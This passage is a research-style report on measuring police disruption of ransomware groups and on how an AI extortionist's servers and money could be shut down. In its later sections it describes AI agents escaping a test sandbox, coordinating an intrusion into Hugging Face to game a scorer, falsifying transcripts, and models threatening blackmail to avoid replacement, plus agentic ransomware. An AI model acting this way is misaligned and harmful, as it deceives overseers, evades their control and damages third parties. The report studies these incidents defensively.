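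| Ransoms reported to FinCEN, 2022–2024 | 3,489 | 55 | 1 (USDT) |

LockBit's savings show why ransomware groups accept bitcoin's lack of privacy. The National Crime Agency could see the group's $110 million in bitcoin but could not move it. If LockBit had kept the same sum in USDT, Tether could have frozen all of it within hours.

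## What has been measured about the effects

Police can count the servers they seize and the coins they freeze, but it is much harder to find out whether fewer people become victims afterwards. Most researchers who have tried count the names that groups post on leak sites. Criminals tend to name a victim only after talks have failed, so victims who pay quickly usually don't appear. Some groups also pad their lists, as LockBit did after Operation Cronos.

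### Seventeen usable cases

Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues published the first systematic study, *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, in 2024. They used a record of 12,250 victims that 134 groups had listed up to 4 March 2024. To find actions against these groups, they ran 670 web searches, one for each combination of group and type of action, and interviewed 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts. They found 29 actions, but in 12 cases the group had already closed or changed its name by then, which left 17 to measure.

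Outcomes were judged mainly by each group's leak site. A group counted as stopped if it listed no more victims, as continuing if it kept listing them, and as rebranded if security researchers had linked it to a new name. Of the 17 actions, seven ended with the group stopping, eight with it continuing and two with a rebrand.

| Action | Group already gone | Continued | Stopped | Rebranded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
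| Arrests | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sanctions | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cryptocurrency freeze | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Free decryption tool | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Takedown of the leak site | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Takedown and arrests | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Takedown and decryption tool | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

Takedowns appear to work best. Eight of the 17 usable actions included one, and five of those eight groups stopped, compared with two of the other nine. But with so few cases, a gap at least this large in favour of takedowns would arise by chance about 12% of the time even if takedowns made no difference. Nine of the 13 experts expected takedowns to be mainly symbolic.

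The number of groups that stopped is also smaller than it appears. The study counts Egregor twice, once for the arrest of its affiliates and once for the takedown six days later. It counts DarkSide as stopped, although it also lists BlackMatter and BlackCat as DarkSide's later names. It counts one group as stopping after sanctions, but by the study's dates all five sanctions came after the sanctioned group's last victim, so the study contains no evidence about sanctions on a group that was still active.

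If each group counts once and DarkSide counts as a rebrand, 13 groups remain. Four stopped (Egregor, NetWalker, Ragnar Locker and Hive), three rebranded and six continued. So under a third stopped, compared with "nearly half" in the study's summary.

### How many would have stopped anyway?

Meurs and colleagues reported that the seven closures were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Their test used a baseline of zero, which assumes that no ransomware group closes without outside action, but groups often close without it. Ragnarok and BlackMatter announced their own closures, and the study lists no action against either. It also cites a Chainalysis estimate that the average ransomware strain lasted 70 days in 2022, down from 265 in 2020.

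The strength of this evidence depends heavily on what share of groups would have stopped anyway, which the study does not estimate. If the share were one in five, seven or more closures in 17 cases would happen by chance about 4% of the time. If it were one in three, that would happen about a third of the time, and the seven closures would be almost no evidence of an effect.

The study also found that police were more likely to act against groups with many victims, especially large companies. A group at its peak is likely to shrink anyway, so part of any decline after police action would have happened without it.

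### Did the groups that continued shrink?

The study's summary also reports fewer victims after an action, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). The comparison is unfair because it sets each group's whole history before the action against only the time left in the data after it.

LockBit listed about 2.7 victims a day in the eight months before the Operation Cronos takedown and about 1.5 a day in the 13 days after it, a fall of roughly 45%. Its site was offline for several of those 13 days. The totals, 1,574 victims before the takedown and 19 after, give an apparent fall of 99%, but the second total covers only those 13 days.

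Cl0p, by contrast, became more active after the authorities recovered the Maastricht University ransom money in July 2022. It listed 131 victims before then and 399 afterwards, and its rate rose from about five a month in the preceding year to about 20. The recovery is very unlikely to have caused the increase, but it evidently did little to restrain the group. That is unsurprising, since the money came from a single ransom paid in 2019.

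The data also end too early to judge ALPHV, which counts as having continued even though its operators ran off with the Change Healthcare ransom in the last week covered.

Displacement is even harder to measure. The researchers found 19 rebrandings, only two of which followed a usable action, and took this as a sign that police action rarely pushes criminals into a new group. However, a list of group names doesn't track affiliates, who can switch groups without either one rebranding, as notchy did when he took his stolen data from ALPHV to RansomHub.

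The researchers recommended frequent small actions over single large ones, but they did not compare the two and acknowledged that more controlled studies were needed. Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student* credited Dutch police with disrupting about half of the groups they targeted, but in the 2024 study the Netherlands took part in only six of the 29 actions, and the United States in 20.

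### LockBit's leak site, checked every six hours

Studying one group closely avoids some of these problems. For *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle* (2025), Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues recorded the state of LockBit's leak site every six hours from June 2023 to December 2024 and followed 1,856 victims.

LockBit was back five days after the takedown with seven copies of its site, down from nine, and by August it had 20. New listings surged in May 2024, levelled off after an arrest in August, and fell steadily after the arrests announced on 1 October. The timing suggests that repeated action did more than the takedown alone, although the sanctions on Khoroshev were also imposed during this period.

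The researchers also looked for changes in how victims behaved. A victim who disappears from the site before the countdown ends may have paid, though the researchers could not confirm that any had. Before Operation Cronos, many removals came more than ten days before the deadline. Afterwards nearly all came in the last five days, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.0019). The researchers concluded that victims took LockBit's threats less seriously and waited. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if LockBit had started giving victims shorter countdowns.

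The data also show a limit of the takedown that the police announcements did not stress. A separate website where LockBit stored stolen files for download stayed online throughout, with the data of about 700 victims. However, LockBit did not relist 77 of the 83 victims whose data its leak site had offered for sale or deletion before the takedown, at an average price of about $905,000.

### Four ways to judge an operation

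A closure rate treats every operation as a success or a failure. Smeets and colleagues propose grading each one on four dimensions instead: how badly it damages its target (severity), how much of the criminal world it affects (scope), how long the damage lasts and whether the target can repair it (longevity and reversibility), and what message other criminals take from it (signalling value).

They use REvil, Emotet, Hive and LockBit as examples. The table lists the main facts of those cases under their four headings, but the descriptions in it are not their ratings.

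| | Severity | Scope | Longevity and reversibility | Signalling value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REvil, 2021 | Lost its web address and trust in its servers | One group | The name ended; BlogXX, a suspected successor, listed victims until January 2023 | Strong inside the group, weaker outside until officials talked |
| Emotet, 2021 | Lost control of about 1.6 million infected machines | Several groups that bought access | Back in almost ten months | Did not deter its operators |
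| Hive, 2023 | Lost its database, keys and sites | One group and its 250 affiliates | Never returned, but its code did | Showed that police could stay hidden for six months |
| LockBit, 2024 | Lost its sites, panel and keys | One very large group | Site back in days, affiliates mostly not | Strongest, through personal messages and a public naming |

The framework is useful mainly because it separates harm to one group from harm to ransomware as a whole. Hive was harmed as much as a group can be, but its end did not prevent a record year for ransoms. Emotet's takedown affected more criminals, but the effects did not last. The framework also discourages officials from treating publicity as impact, which is tempting in a case like LockBit.

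These measurements cannot show which operation was best, because that depends on how much a month without Emotet matters compared with the permanent end of Hive. They also do not show why a group declined, since the reasons may have nothing to do with the police.

### Ransom payments and victim counts

Chainalysis has the longest series of ransom estimates. For 2023, the table uses the figure in Security Magazine's *Countering ransomware*, and the victim counts come from several companies.

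| Year | Estimated ransom payments | Victims named on leak sites |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $905 million, revised from about $350 million | – |
| 2021 | $983 million | – |
| 2022 | Below 2021 | – |
| 2023 | Over $1 billion | 1,179 in the fourth quarter |
| 2024 | 35% below 2023 | 1,312 in the fourth quarter |
| 2025 | Roughly $800 million | Highest on record |
| 2026 | No full-year estimate yet | 1,042 in the 30 days to 22 August |

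Two of the payment entries are inferences. Chainalysis puts the total for 2019 to 2023 at about $3.8 billion, which leaves at most about $900 million for 2019 and 2022 together. The 2025 entry comes from Chainalysis's estimate that ransomware made up about 1% of the $82 billion laundered that year.

Analysts revise these totals upward for years, so the fall in 2024 may turn out to be smaller than it now appears. A revision as large as the one for 2020 is less likely now, because analysts know far more ransom addresses than they did then.

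Victim counts rose while payments fell. In April 2024 the consultancy S-RM (2024) reported the first steady decline in victims since 2022, after the operations against the largest groups, but warned that it was too soon to tell whether the decline would last. It did not last, and the fourth-quarter figures in the table, from *Ransomware 2025* (2025), show an 11% rise in the year that included Operation Cronos. Broadcom's *Ransomware 2026* (2026) also found a record count for 2025. The August 2026 figure comes from RansomLook and may cover more sites, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

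The number of victims listed on leak sites can rise without an increase in attacks. Suppose criminals attack 100 companies, 40 pay, and the other 60 are listed. If they attack another 100 the next year and only 30 pay, the sites list 70. The victim count has risen by 17%, while the number of payments has fallen by a quarter.

The best evidence of LockBit's own income after Operation Cronos is the roughly $700,000 that researchers traced in the database stolen in 2025. That is about $130,000 a month, down 98% from about $6.6 million a month before the takedown. But the database may leave out LockBit's better affiliates. It also starts ten months after the takedown, so the fall includes the effect of the later sanctions and arrests.

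### Other reasons for falling payments

Police action is only one possible reason criminals are earning less. Google Cloud also lists better security, quicker recovery by victims, smaller and less frequent payments, and quarrels among the criminals.

Backups are the simplest explanation, but they don't stop attackers from publishing stolen data. Meurs and colleagues cite their earlier finding that victims were willing to pay 5.5 times as much when the attackers had also copied their files. Backups alone should therefore reduce payments for decryption keys much more than payments to keep stolen data private.

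Victims may also refuse to pay because they no longer believe the criminals, after cases such as the second ransom demand over Change Healthcare's data and the police disclosures about LockBit. Fear of sanctions discourages payment too.

The growing number of small groups could also matter. Victims have less reason to trust a group with no track record, and small groups may attack smaller companies, which can afford less. Takedowns would be part of the cause if they scattered affiliates who had worked for a few large brands.

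RansomHub was the most active ransomware group when it suddenly shut down in April 2025. Broadcom found a clear dip in claimed attacks that month, followed by a quick recovery. This is rough evidence that a police operation against one group probably cannot reduce the total number of attacks for long.

### A better-measured market

Researchers know much more about police action against DDoS-for-hire services, which flood a website or home connection with traffic for a few dollars a month. *Assessing the Aftermath* examines the effects of two waves of seizures. In December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 services, about half of those operating, and in May 2023 police seized 11.

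The researchers could count attacks independently of what the criminals advertised. They had nearly 15 million attack records from decoy servers, which imitate the badly configured machines that attackers use to amplify traffic, and another 33 million from a company that defends networks. These records began well before the first seizures, so they showed what a normal month looked like. Every Monday, the researchers also recorded how many attacks each service claimed on its website. Police redirected visitors from the seized web addresses to a page the researchers ran, so the researchers could count the customers who still came looking for the services.

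| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11 |
| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20% to 40% | Minimal |

The services that came back under new addresses lost 80% to 90% of their visitors. Attacks fell much less, and the reduction lasted at most about six weeks. Looking only at the services would have made the operation seem a great success, and judging Operation Cronos by LockBit's decline has roughly the same problem.

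The six-week figure may not carry over to ransomware. Customers of these services are often teenagers who can find another one in minutes. A ransomware affiliate needs a group he trusts with large sums, though he also has much more to gain from finding one.

In an earlier campaign, from December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people in Britain that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months, while attacks on other countries, which served as a rough control group, continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

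### What could still be measured

Existing data could fill some of the gaps. Meurs and colleagues already have the listing dates of more than 100 groups that faced none of the actions they studied. Comparing those groups with targeted groups of similar size and age would replace the baseline of zero with a realistic one. Counting victims per month over equal periods would correct the comparison for groups that continued. Their list of actions may miss cases reported only in Chinese or Japanese. Cybil Portal's *Ransomware Countermeasures Tracker* (2025), which lists government actions, could help fill gaps in it.

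Police also hold databases, such as Hive's, that record ransom demands, negotiations and payments. Investigators could use several of these databases to work out what share of victims paid each group and whether that share fell after another group was taken down. This would help to distinguish a fall in attacks from a fall in payments, which is not possible with leak-site data.

Police could also learn more about the effects of takedowns from how they time them. Meurs and colleagues point out that randomised trials of police action raise legal and ethical problems. But when investigators are ready to take down several groups and can only act against one at a time, they could draw lots for the order. The groups still waiting would then serve as a comparison.

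The largest gap in the evidence is what affiliates do after a takedown. Investigators could look for LockBit's and Hive's known affiliates in the panels of other groups, or trace their cryptocurrency to new ransoms, to see how many quit and how many moved to another group.

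## How exposed an AI extortionist's servers and money would be

People ran all the groups in those measurements. Criminals have since handed much of the work to AI models, and in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack. Whether the authorities could use their existing tools against an AI extortionist depends on who controls the model. A criminal can use a hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers, or run an agent on an open model, which anyone may download. A misaligned AI, one with aims its developers did not intend, could also act without an owner.

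### Extortion with a hosted model

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in a month, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. He threatened to publish the data rather than encrypting it, and usually demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin.

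The criminal gave Claude a file of his preferred methods and falsely claimed to be testing his clients' security. Claude chose how to get into the networks and which files to copy. It worked out how much to demand based on each victim's finances, and wrote the ransom notes. It also drew up other ways to profit from the data, such as selling it or blackmailing the people named in it.

Anthropic banned the accounts, began building software to recognise similar misuse, and passed technical details to other companies. It did not say whether any victim had paid or whether anyone had identified the criminal. The ban could not recover what he had already stolen, and he could try another company's model. But the ban cut off his access to the model that did most of the work in his operation, without a court order or a raid.

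### JadePuffer

On 1 July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first ransomware attack carried out from start to finish by a language model. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an agent that entered a server through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The agent searched the server for passwords, then attacked its real target, another organisation's database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases. According to a comment in its code, the data was safe on another machine, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

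Clark had several reasons to think that a model was running the attack. The agent ran more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with notes explaining their purpose. After one failed login, it found the likely cause and sent a working fix in 31 seconds. It also responded to text planted for it to find in a way that made sense only if it understood the text. This is good evidence that a model wrote and corrected the code, but weaker evidence that nobody was supervising, because a person could have watched without typing anything.

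A person certainly prepared the JadePuffer attack. Clark told CyberScoop (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*) that a human had chosen the victim and set up both the command server and the server meant for stolen data. The agent also used a database administrator's password that it had not found during the attack, so someone had probably stolen the password earlier. Aaron Walton, an analyst quoted in Scholes (2026), *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, complained that people were using the name JadePuffer for the software and forgetting its owner, who looked like an amateur.

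Brandefense (2026) pointed out that the case rests on one security company's report, which no government agency or independent body has confirmed. Sysdig saw only part of the operation. The Langflow server was probably Sysdig's own decoy, since Clark mentions planted text and files captured in a restricted environment. He could not see the agent's instructions or tell which model it used. CyberScoop reported evidence of several models, but its only detail was that the agent had collected access keys for several companies' models. The agent could have stolen those keys without using them, so JadePuffer may have run on a hosted model or an open one.

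The attack was incompetent as extortion. The program generated a random decryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example in programmers' manuals, and the model may have reproduced it from its training data. The address also works, and has received about 46 bitcoin, all quickly transferred out. Clark could not tell whether it belonged to the attacker or to someone else.

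The security company ZeroFox thought that agents at the time were likely to produce broken demands like this one, and had seen no ready-made kits for such attacks on sale. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, Sysdig reported on 20 July that JadePuffer had returned to the same Langflow server with a purpose-built encryption program that targeted about 180 file types, including many that hold AI models.

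### Agents that attacked without orders

The nearest known example of an AI acting on no one's behalf did not involve extortion. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. According to an OpenAI technical report, agents exploited a flaw in the company's internal software store on 8 July and reached the internet. They then used passwords that others had left exposed online to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

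OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they improvised in the software store. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible exercises and were looking for ways to cheat. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

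The agents made no demands, but they gained the kind of access an extortionist needs. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control over several groups of machines. They took passwords, source code and some private data. The customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to ExploitGym, according to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

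Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company spotted the intrusion with the help of AI monitoring. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents had been leaving each other messages in the software store since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI took the store offline after finding that agents had taken administrator control of it. Testing resumed on 7 July, one day before the new escape.

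OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, after a separate alarm, and then stopped the tests. The attack had ended a week earlier. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July. Many of the agents' runs had ended by then, including those of all the main coordinators, and the attack had produced little that helped them cheat. Agents with no time limit might well have continued.

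When Hugging Face and OpenAI compared notes, Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records, though it would still have had to work out what the name meant. The security company Vectra AI therefore probably went too far when it argued, in *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, that investigators would have had almost nothing to identify the attacker by if OpenAI had not come forward.

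### Who can switch off the model

Unlike a ransomware group, an AI extortionist has a single component that does its thinking, and several companies may be able to turn it off. The table is mostly inference from how these companies' services work, since few public cases have tested it.

| Who could act | Criminal using a hosted model | Owner running an open model | AI with no owner |
|---|---|---|---|
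| Model's developer | Can close the account and refuse further requests | Cannot recall files that others have downloaded | Can stop copies on its own machines but not elsewhere |
| Cloud company | Can close command and storage servers | Can also stop the model if it runs there | Can stop any copy that runs there |
| Seller of rented chips | Usually plays no part | Can end the rental | Can end the rental |

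Developers of hosted models are in the strongest position to stop an attack, because the attacker's agent must send a request to the developer's computers for every step. Clark warned that criminals also run agents on stolen accounts, which makes the attacks almost free, but the developer or the account's rightful owner can cancel those accounts too. The developer may have to ban the same criminal repeatedly, because a criminal can open or steal another account.

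The developer may also hold a better record of the crime than the FBI found in Hive's database. The agent's conversation can show its instructions, its victims and what it took. If the developer keeps such records, it can warn victims and give police evidence without hacking anyone. However, a misaligned AI's records need checking. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, on a small scale, to deceive the scorer.

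If the extortionist runs on an open model, the developer cannot shut it off, so police have to find the machine. They could do this much as Dutch police found Playboy's server. Seizing the model's files would achieve little because the owner could download them again. Seizing the agent's notes on its victims, its stolen passwords and its wallet would do more damage to the operation.

Large models need several expensive chips with a lot of memory. Most infected office computers could not run one, so an AI extortionist that relies on a large model could be hosted in fewer places than a leak site. A bulletproof host could rent out such chips, but it would risk losing expensive equipment in a raid. This advantage for the police will shrink as smaller models improve.

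An AI without an owner would be easiest to stop while it still ran on its developer's machines, as OpenAI's agents did. OpenAI could stop them as soon as it understood what was happening, but the shutdown still took days. It reported all work with the model family shut down by 23 July, then found and stopped another version it had missed on 29 July. Outside the developer's machines, the AI would have to be found like any agent running on an open model.

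### How fast a shutdown has to be

The break-in happens too quickly for police to stop. Roey Eliyahu, who runs Salt Security, said in ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* that defenders now have seconds rather than hours between the first warning and serious damage. He may be overstating the speed, since he sells security products and the Hugging Face attack took hours to spread. But even hours are far shorter than the weeks that a request for a foreign court's help can take. Only the victim, the model's developer or a hosting company could act in time to prevent the theft.

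The extortion itself is slower because the agent has to wait for people to respond. The notes in the August 2025 case gave victims 48 to 72 hours to pay. A shutdown on the second day would come too late to protect the data but could still interrupt the negotiation. Police would therefore have days to help the current victim. If the agent kept using the same servers, they could take longer and still protect later victims, as the FBI did inside Hive.

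Investigators can also use AI to work faster. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine. Safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests because they could not distinguish its staff from attackers, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers. The company reported finishing in hours what would usually have taken days. Police would benefit from arranging access to a suitable model before they need one.

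### What copies change

Shutting down one rented machine stops an AI extortionist only if no copies of the model are running elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, published in April 2025, tested the skills an AI would need to spread by itself: obtaining money and computers, copying its own files, installing them elsewhere and staying running. The best model then available passed more than half its attempts in 15 of 20 task groups, but models still struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that lasted. By the end of 2025 the institute reported that two models had succeeded in more than 60% of its self-replication tests, though it thought a real-world attempt was unlikely to work.

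Those tests used simplified conditions and older models. In the July 2026 incident, agents did some of the same things on real systems. They took over machines, created administrator accounts for later use and shared what they learned. OpenAI's account of the attack doesn't mention any agent copying the model itself to an outside machine, so the incident is evidence about only part of the problem. The researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) did not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar escapes.

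If an AI had copies with several hosting companies, the companies would need to shut them down at almost the same time. After a partial shutdown, the AI could start new copies within hours if it had somewhere to run them. Police needed two years to prepare the seizure of LockBit's 34 servers in eight countries. Getting a court order for each machine would be too slow, so the shutdown would depend mainly on companies that could act under their own terms of service and share information in advance.

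One copy can also expose others, because copies may share a wallet, a storage account or instructions. OpenAI's investigators found that the agents had stored stolen data and tools in a single account with an outside company, and its contents led them to Hugging Face. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that had served as message boards.

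Anything investigators miss can help the next copy of the AI. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in a shared store, and used them to regain administrator access. Police who switch off an AI's machines would also have to cancel every password it had stolen and look for data it had stored elsewhere. They need to do the same with a human group, but a new affiliate would take longer to find and use what the last one left.

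### Command servers and decryption keys

An agent that attacks other people's computers needs a way to control them. JadePuffer used an ordinary command server, which the infected Langflow machine contacted every 30 minutes. The address its code gave for stolen data belonged to InterServer, an American hosting company. Police could seize both kinds of server, as they have done with botnets, and an American warrant would probably have been enough to seize the one at InterServer.

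OpenAI's agents placed commands in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform. A small program on the infected machines checked the dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results there. In such a case police would have no criminal server to seize. The platform can delete the account without a warrant, but the account is hard to notice among legitimate ones. In both attacks the programs on the victims' machines waited for instructions and did not contain a model, so they would have been useless once investigators blocked the instructions. A machine able to run its own copy of the model could continue the attack without outside instructions.

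Decryption keys are less likely to help victims than they were with Hive. The August 2025 criminal encrypted nothing, so there were no keys to recover. JadePuffer's agent did not save its key, but it evidently read the output of its commands, because it used it to correct its errors. If that output included the key, a copy might survive in the owner's records or, with a hosted model, in the developer's. Clark considered the data unrecoverable, and nobody has reported finding such a copy.

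A more competent agent would have to keep its decryption keys somewhere until victims paid, and police could copy them. This would be easiest if all copies of the agent kept their keys in one shared store. If each copy held only its own victims' keys, police would have to reach every machine before its files disappeared, and shutting the agent down quickly could destroy the keys too. Police would have to choose between stopping the attack and saving the data, as the FBI did when it considered how long to stay inside Hive.

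### The wallet

In an extortion like the August 2025 case, the criminal can keep the wallet himself. Investigators could then go after his money as they would a ransomware affiliate's. They could do the same with an agent whose owner collects the ransoms.

An AI that made its own payments would need constant access to a private key. A careful person can write the key on paper and lock it away, but software needs it kept on a connected machine or by a service that signs payments on request. Police who seized the machine might also get the money. If every copy of the AI could make payments, each would give police another place to seize the key. The July agents were careless with secrets. They posted stolen passwords where other agents could read them and left key material in a store open to anyone on the system. They were not guarding their own money, though, so this is only weak evidence of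 how an AI would treat its wallet.

Police would also need to secure the money before seizing the servers, because software can watch an address continuously and move the coins as soon as a server goes down. If investigators already had the private key, they should transfer the coins first. If the money were in an exchange account, they should have it frozen first. An account would require somebody's identity papers, which an AI does not have. It could use a stolen or bought identity, like those behind AudiA6's accounts, but the exchange could still freeze the money.

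The law may not work well against an AI that has no owner. The Tornado Cash ruling showed that it is hard to sanction something nobody owns. Civil forfeiture looks more promising because it does not need a named owner. Prosecutors would still have to connect the money to a crime, and it is unclear whether a court would find that a crime had occurred if no person had intended the hacking.

### Does an AI need to cash out?

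Affiliates need exchanges and launderers because they want ordinary money. An AI has no living expenses. It mainly needs computing, and some hosting companies and sellers of rented chips accept cryptocurrency. It could also buy internet domains and other online services. In 2025 the American exchange Coinbase launched x402, a standard that lets software pay for web services in stablecoins. An AI that spent its ransoms directly in cryptocurrency could avoid many of the exchanges and launderers against which police have had their best results.

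A single ransom could pay for years of an AI's computing. Suppose a large model needs eight chips that each rent for $3 an hour, or about $210,000 a year in total. The attackers' share of the Tampa company's ransom, a little over $1 million, would keep one copy running for almost five years. Seizing 1% of such an AI's income would hardly affect it, and seizing half would still leave it with years of computing.

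But each payment for computing would also give investigators a lead, because the seller knows which machine the AI is using. If investigators can trace a ransom to that seller, they can ask it to switch the machine off. They would not need an exchange to identify anyone, as it might when an affiliate sells bitcoin. Rent is due every month, so the AI would keep creating new evidence. A stablecoin's issuer could also freeze the AI's balance between payments.

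Cryptocurrency cannot yet buy everything an AI might want. Large cloud companies generally expect a payment card and may check customers' identities, and large chip orders usually involve contracts. Buying equipment or premises would require people to sign papers and receive deliveries. An AI could pay people to do this, but it would depend on partners whom police could question or arrest.

Financial pressure would matter much less if the AI paid for nothing. An agent can run on stolen accounts that its victims pay for, and OpenAI paid for the July agents' computing while they attacked Hugging Face. In these cases, cancelling the account or stopping the run matters more than finding a wallet.

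### A demand for something other than money

An AI might use stolen data to demand something other than money, such as access to a system or a promise not to shut it down. In a simulation that Anthropic published in 2025, models facing replacement threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The simulation shows that a threat need not involve a ransom, but it is poor evidence of how often this would happen in practice, because the setting was fictional and designed to leave the models few choices.

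If an AI demanded a password instead of money, investigators would have no payment to trace and exchanges would have no funds to freeze. A ban on paying a sanctioned group would not stop a frightened employee from handing the password over. The authorities could still try to seize any money the AI used to pay for computing. Otherwise they would depend on switching off the model, protecting the stolen data and persuading the victim to report the threat.

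A demand to be left running is also hard for one victim to satisfy. An employee might agree not to shut down an agent, but his employer, the model's developer or the company that rented out the machine could still do so. The AI would have to threaten all of them or keep the threat hidden from everyone else. A victim who reported it quickly would therefore give several companies a chance to shut the AI down.

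## Which tactics depend on human weaknesses

A hosting company can switch off a rented machine whether a person or an AI is using it, but other tactics work only on people. In May 2026 Japanese police detained Vladimir K., a Russian whom German investigators suspect of writing software for Qilin, while he was on holiday in Osaka. Japan sent him to Germany in October, according to The Insider's *Japan extradites Russian man to Germany over role in Qilin ransomware group* (2026). Police could not catch an AI extortionist this way, though they might catch someone who worked for it.

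### Sorting the tactics

Meurs and colleagues group police actions by how they change the risk, reward and effort that a criminal weighs. Arrests and sanctions increase the risk, freezes and free decryption tools reduce the reward, and takedowns increase the effort. An AI might also weigh effort and reward, but most of the risk is prison, which does not apply to it. The table sorts the tactics by the weakness each one exploits. Its last column is mostly inference because the authorities have tried few of these tactics on an AI.

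| Tactic | Weakness it uses | Would an AI extortionist share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest abroad | The suspect travels | No, but its owner or helpers might |
| Charges, rewards and public naming | Fear of prison; associates who want the reward | No, except through its owner or helpers |
| Personal messages, as in LockBit's panel | Partners fear exposure and blame the operators | Only if it works with people |
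| Informants and leakers | Grudges, greed, loyalty to a country | Yes among human helpers, unknown among copies |
| Sanctions | Victims and insurers fear fines | Yes, if a government can legally list it or its owner |
| Tracing money to a named customer | Criminals want ordinary money | Less, if it spends cryptocurrency directly |
| Secret access to records | Administrators overlook intruders | Yes |
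| Seizing servers | Machines stand where police can reach them | Yes, though copies may run elsewhere |
| Copying decryption keys | Operators store keys together | Yes, if it encrypts data and keeps the keys |
| Seizing coins | A company or a connected machine holds the private key | Yes, probably more than a careful person |
| Sending false data | Programs accept a file in the right format | Yes, and planted text may mislead the model too |
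| Closing the model account | The attacker depends on a developer's service | Yes, if it uses a hosted model |

Sanctions exploit a human weakness in the victim rather than the extortionist. A company that fears a fine will refuse to pay an AI as readily as it refuses to pay Khoroshev, provided its lawyers can find a name on the sanctions list.

The 2020 operation against TrickBot exploited the way infected machines accepted new files, and did not depend on frightening anyone. Krebs on Security (2022) reported from leaked chats that American hackers sent the machines a false file with the highest possible version number, so that they would reject any later file from the criminals. The criminals noticed within hours, but one of their leaders wrote that he did not know how to get the machines back, and rebuilding took several weeks. An AI that controlled other people's computers in this way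 would be open to the same trick.

### The Conti leaks of 2022

Those chats, from Conti, are the best record of how human failings hurt a ransomware group. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Conti announced its "full support" for the Russian government and threatened the infrastructure of Russia's enemies. Later that day, according to ProPublica, it said it was not allied with any government and condemned the war. On 27 February a Twitter account called Contileaks began publishing the group's internal messages. The first archive went back to January 2021, and later ones covered parts of 2020.

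Better evidence suggests that the leaker was an outsider, although Computer Weekly's *Did the Conti ransomware crew orchestrate its own demise* (2022) blamed the leak on disgruntled affiliates. Alex Holden, founder of the security company Hold Security, told Krebs on Security that the leaker was a Ukrainian researcher who had never been an affiliate. Lyngaas interviewed the man for CNN in *‘I can fight with a keyboard’*, calling him Danylo, after checking that he had access to the leaker's Twitter account. Danylo said he had first got into the criminals' systems in 2016 and had passed information to European police for years. He would not explain how he got in, so the date rests on his word.

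Danylo had watched Conti quietly until its statement about the war enraged him. Holden told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) that the leak might never have happened if the gang had stayed out of politics, and noted that its members included Ukrainians. According to Synack's *Inside the Conti leaks rattling the cybercrime underground*, Conti's administrators could not get rid of him even after they knew about the leak, since he went on to publish newer messages.

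Danylo said an FBI agent asked him to stop leaking. The bureau declined to comment, but a US law enforcement official called the leak reckless because it warned the group that someone was inside its systems. John Fokker, a former Dutch police investigator, thought the leaked messages contained enough evidence to charge important members.

The messages also showed that the group was badly run day to day. Most employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month, and many complained of working for days without sleep or breaks, according to Krebs on Security (2022). Low-paid staff left often, and rival groups tried to recruit the best people. Several times a week someone had to ask for money to pay overdue bills for servers and domains. In September 2020 an employee admitted that they had forgotten to renew a domain and probably lost the infected machines that depended on it. *Money Over Morals* (2023)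 found from the bitcoin addresses in the leak that staff also had much of their pay sent to exchanges that check customers' identities.

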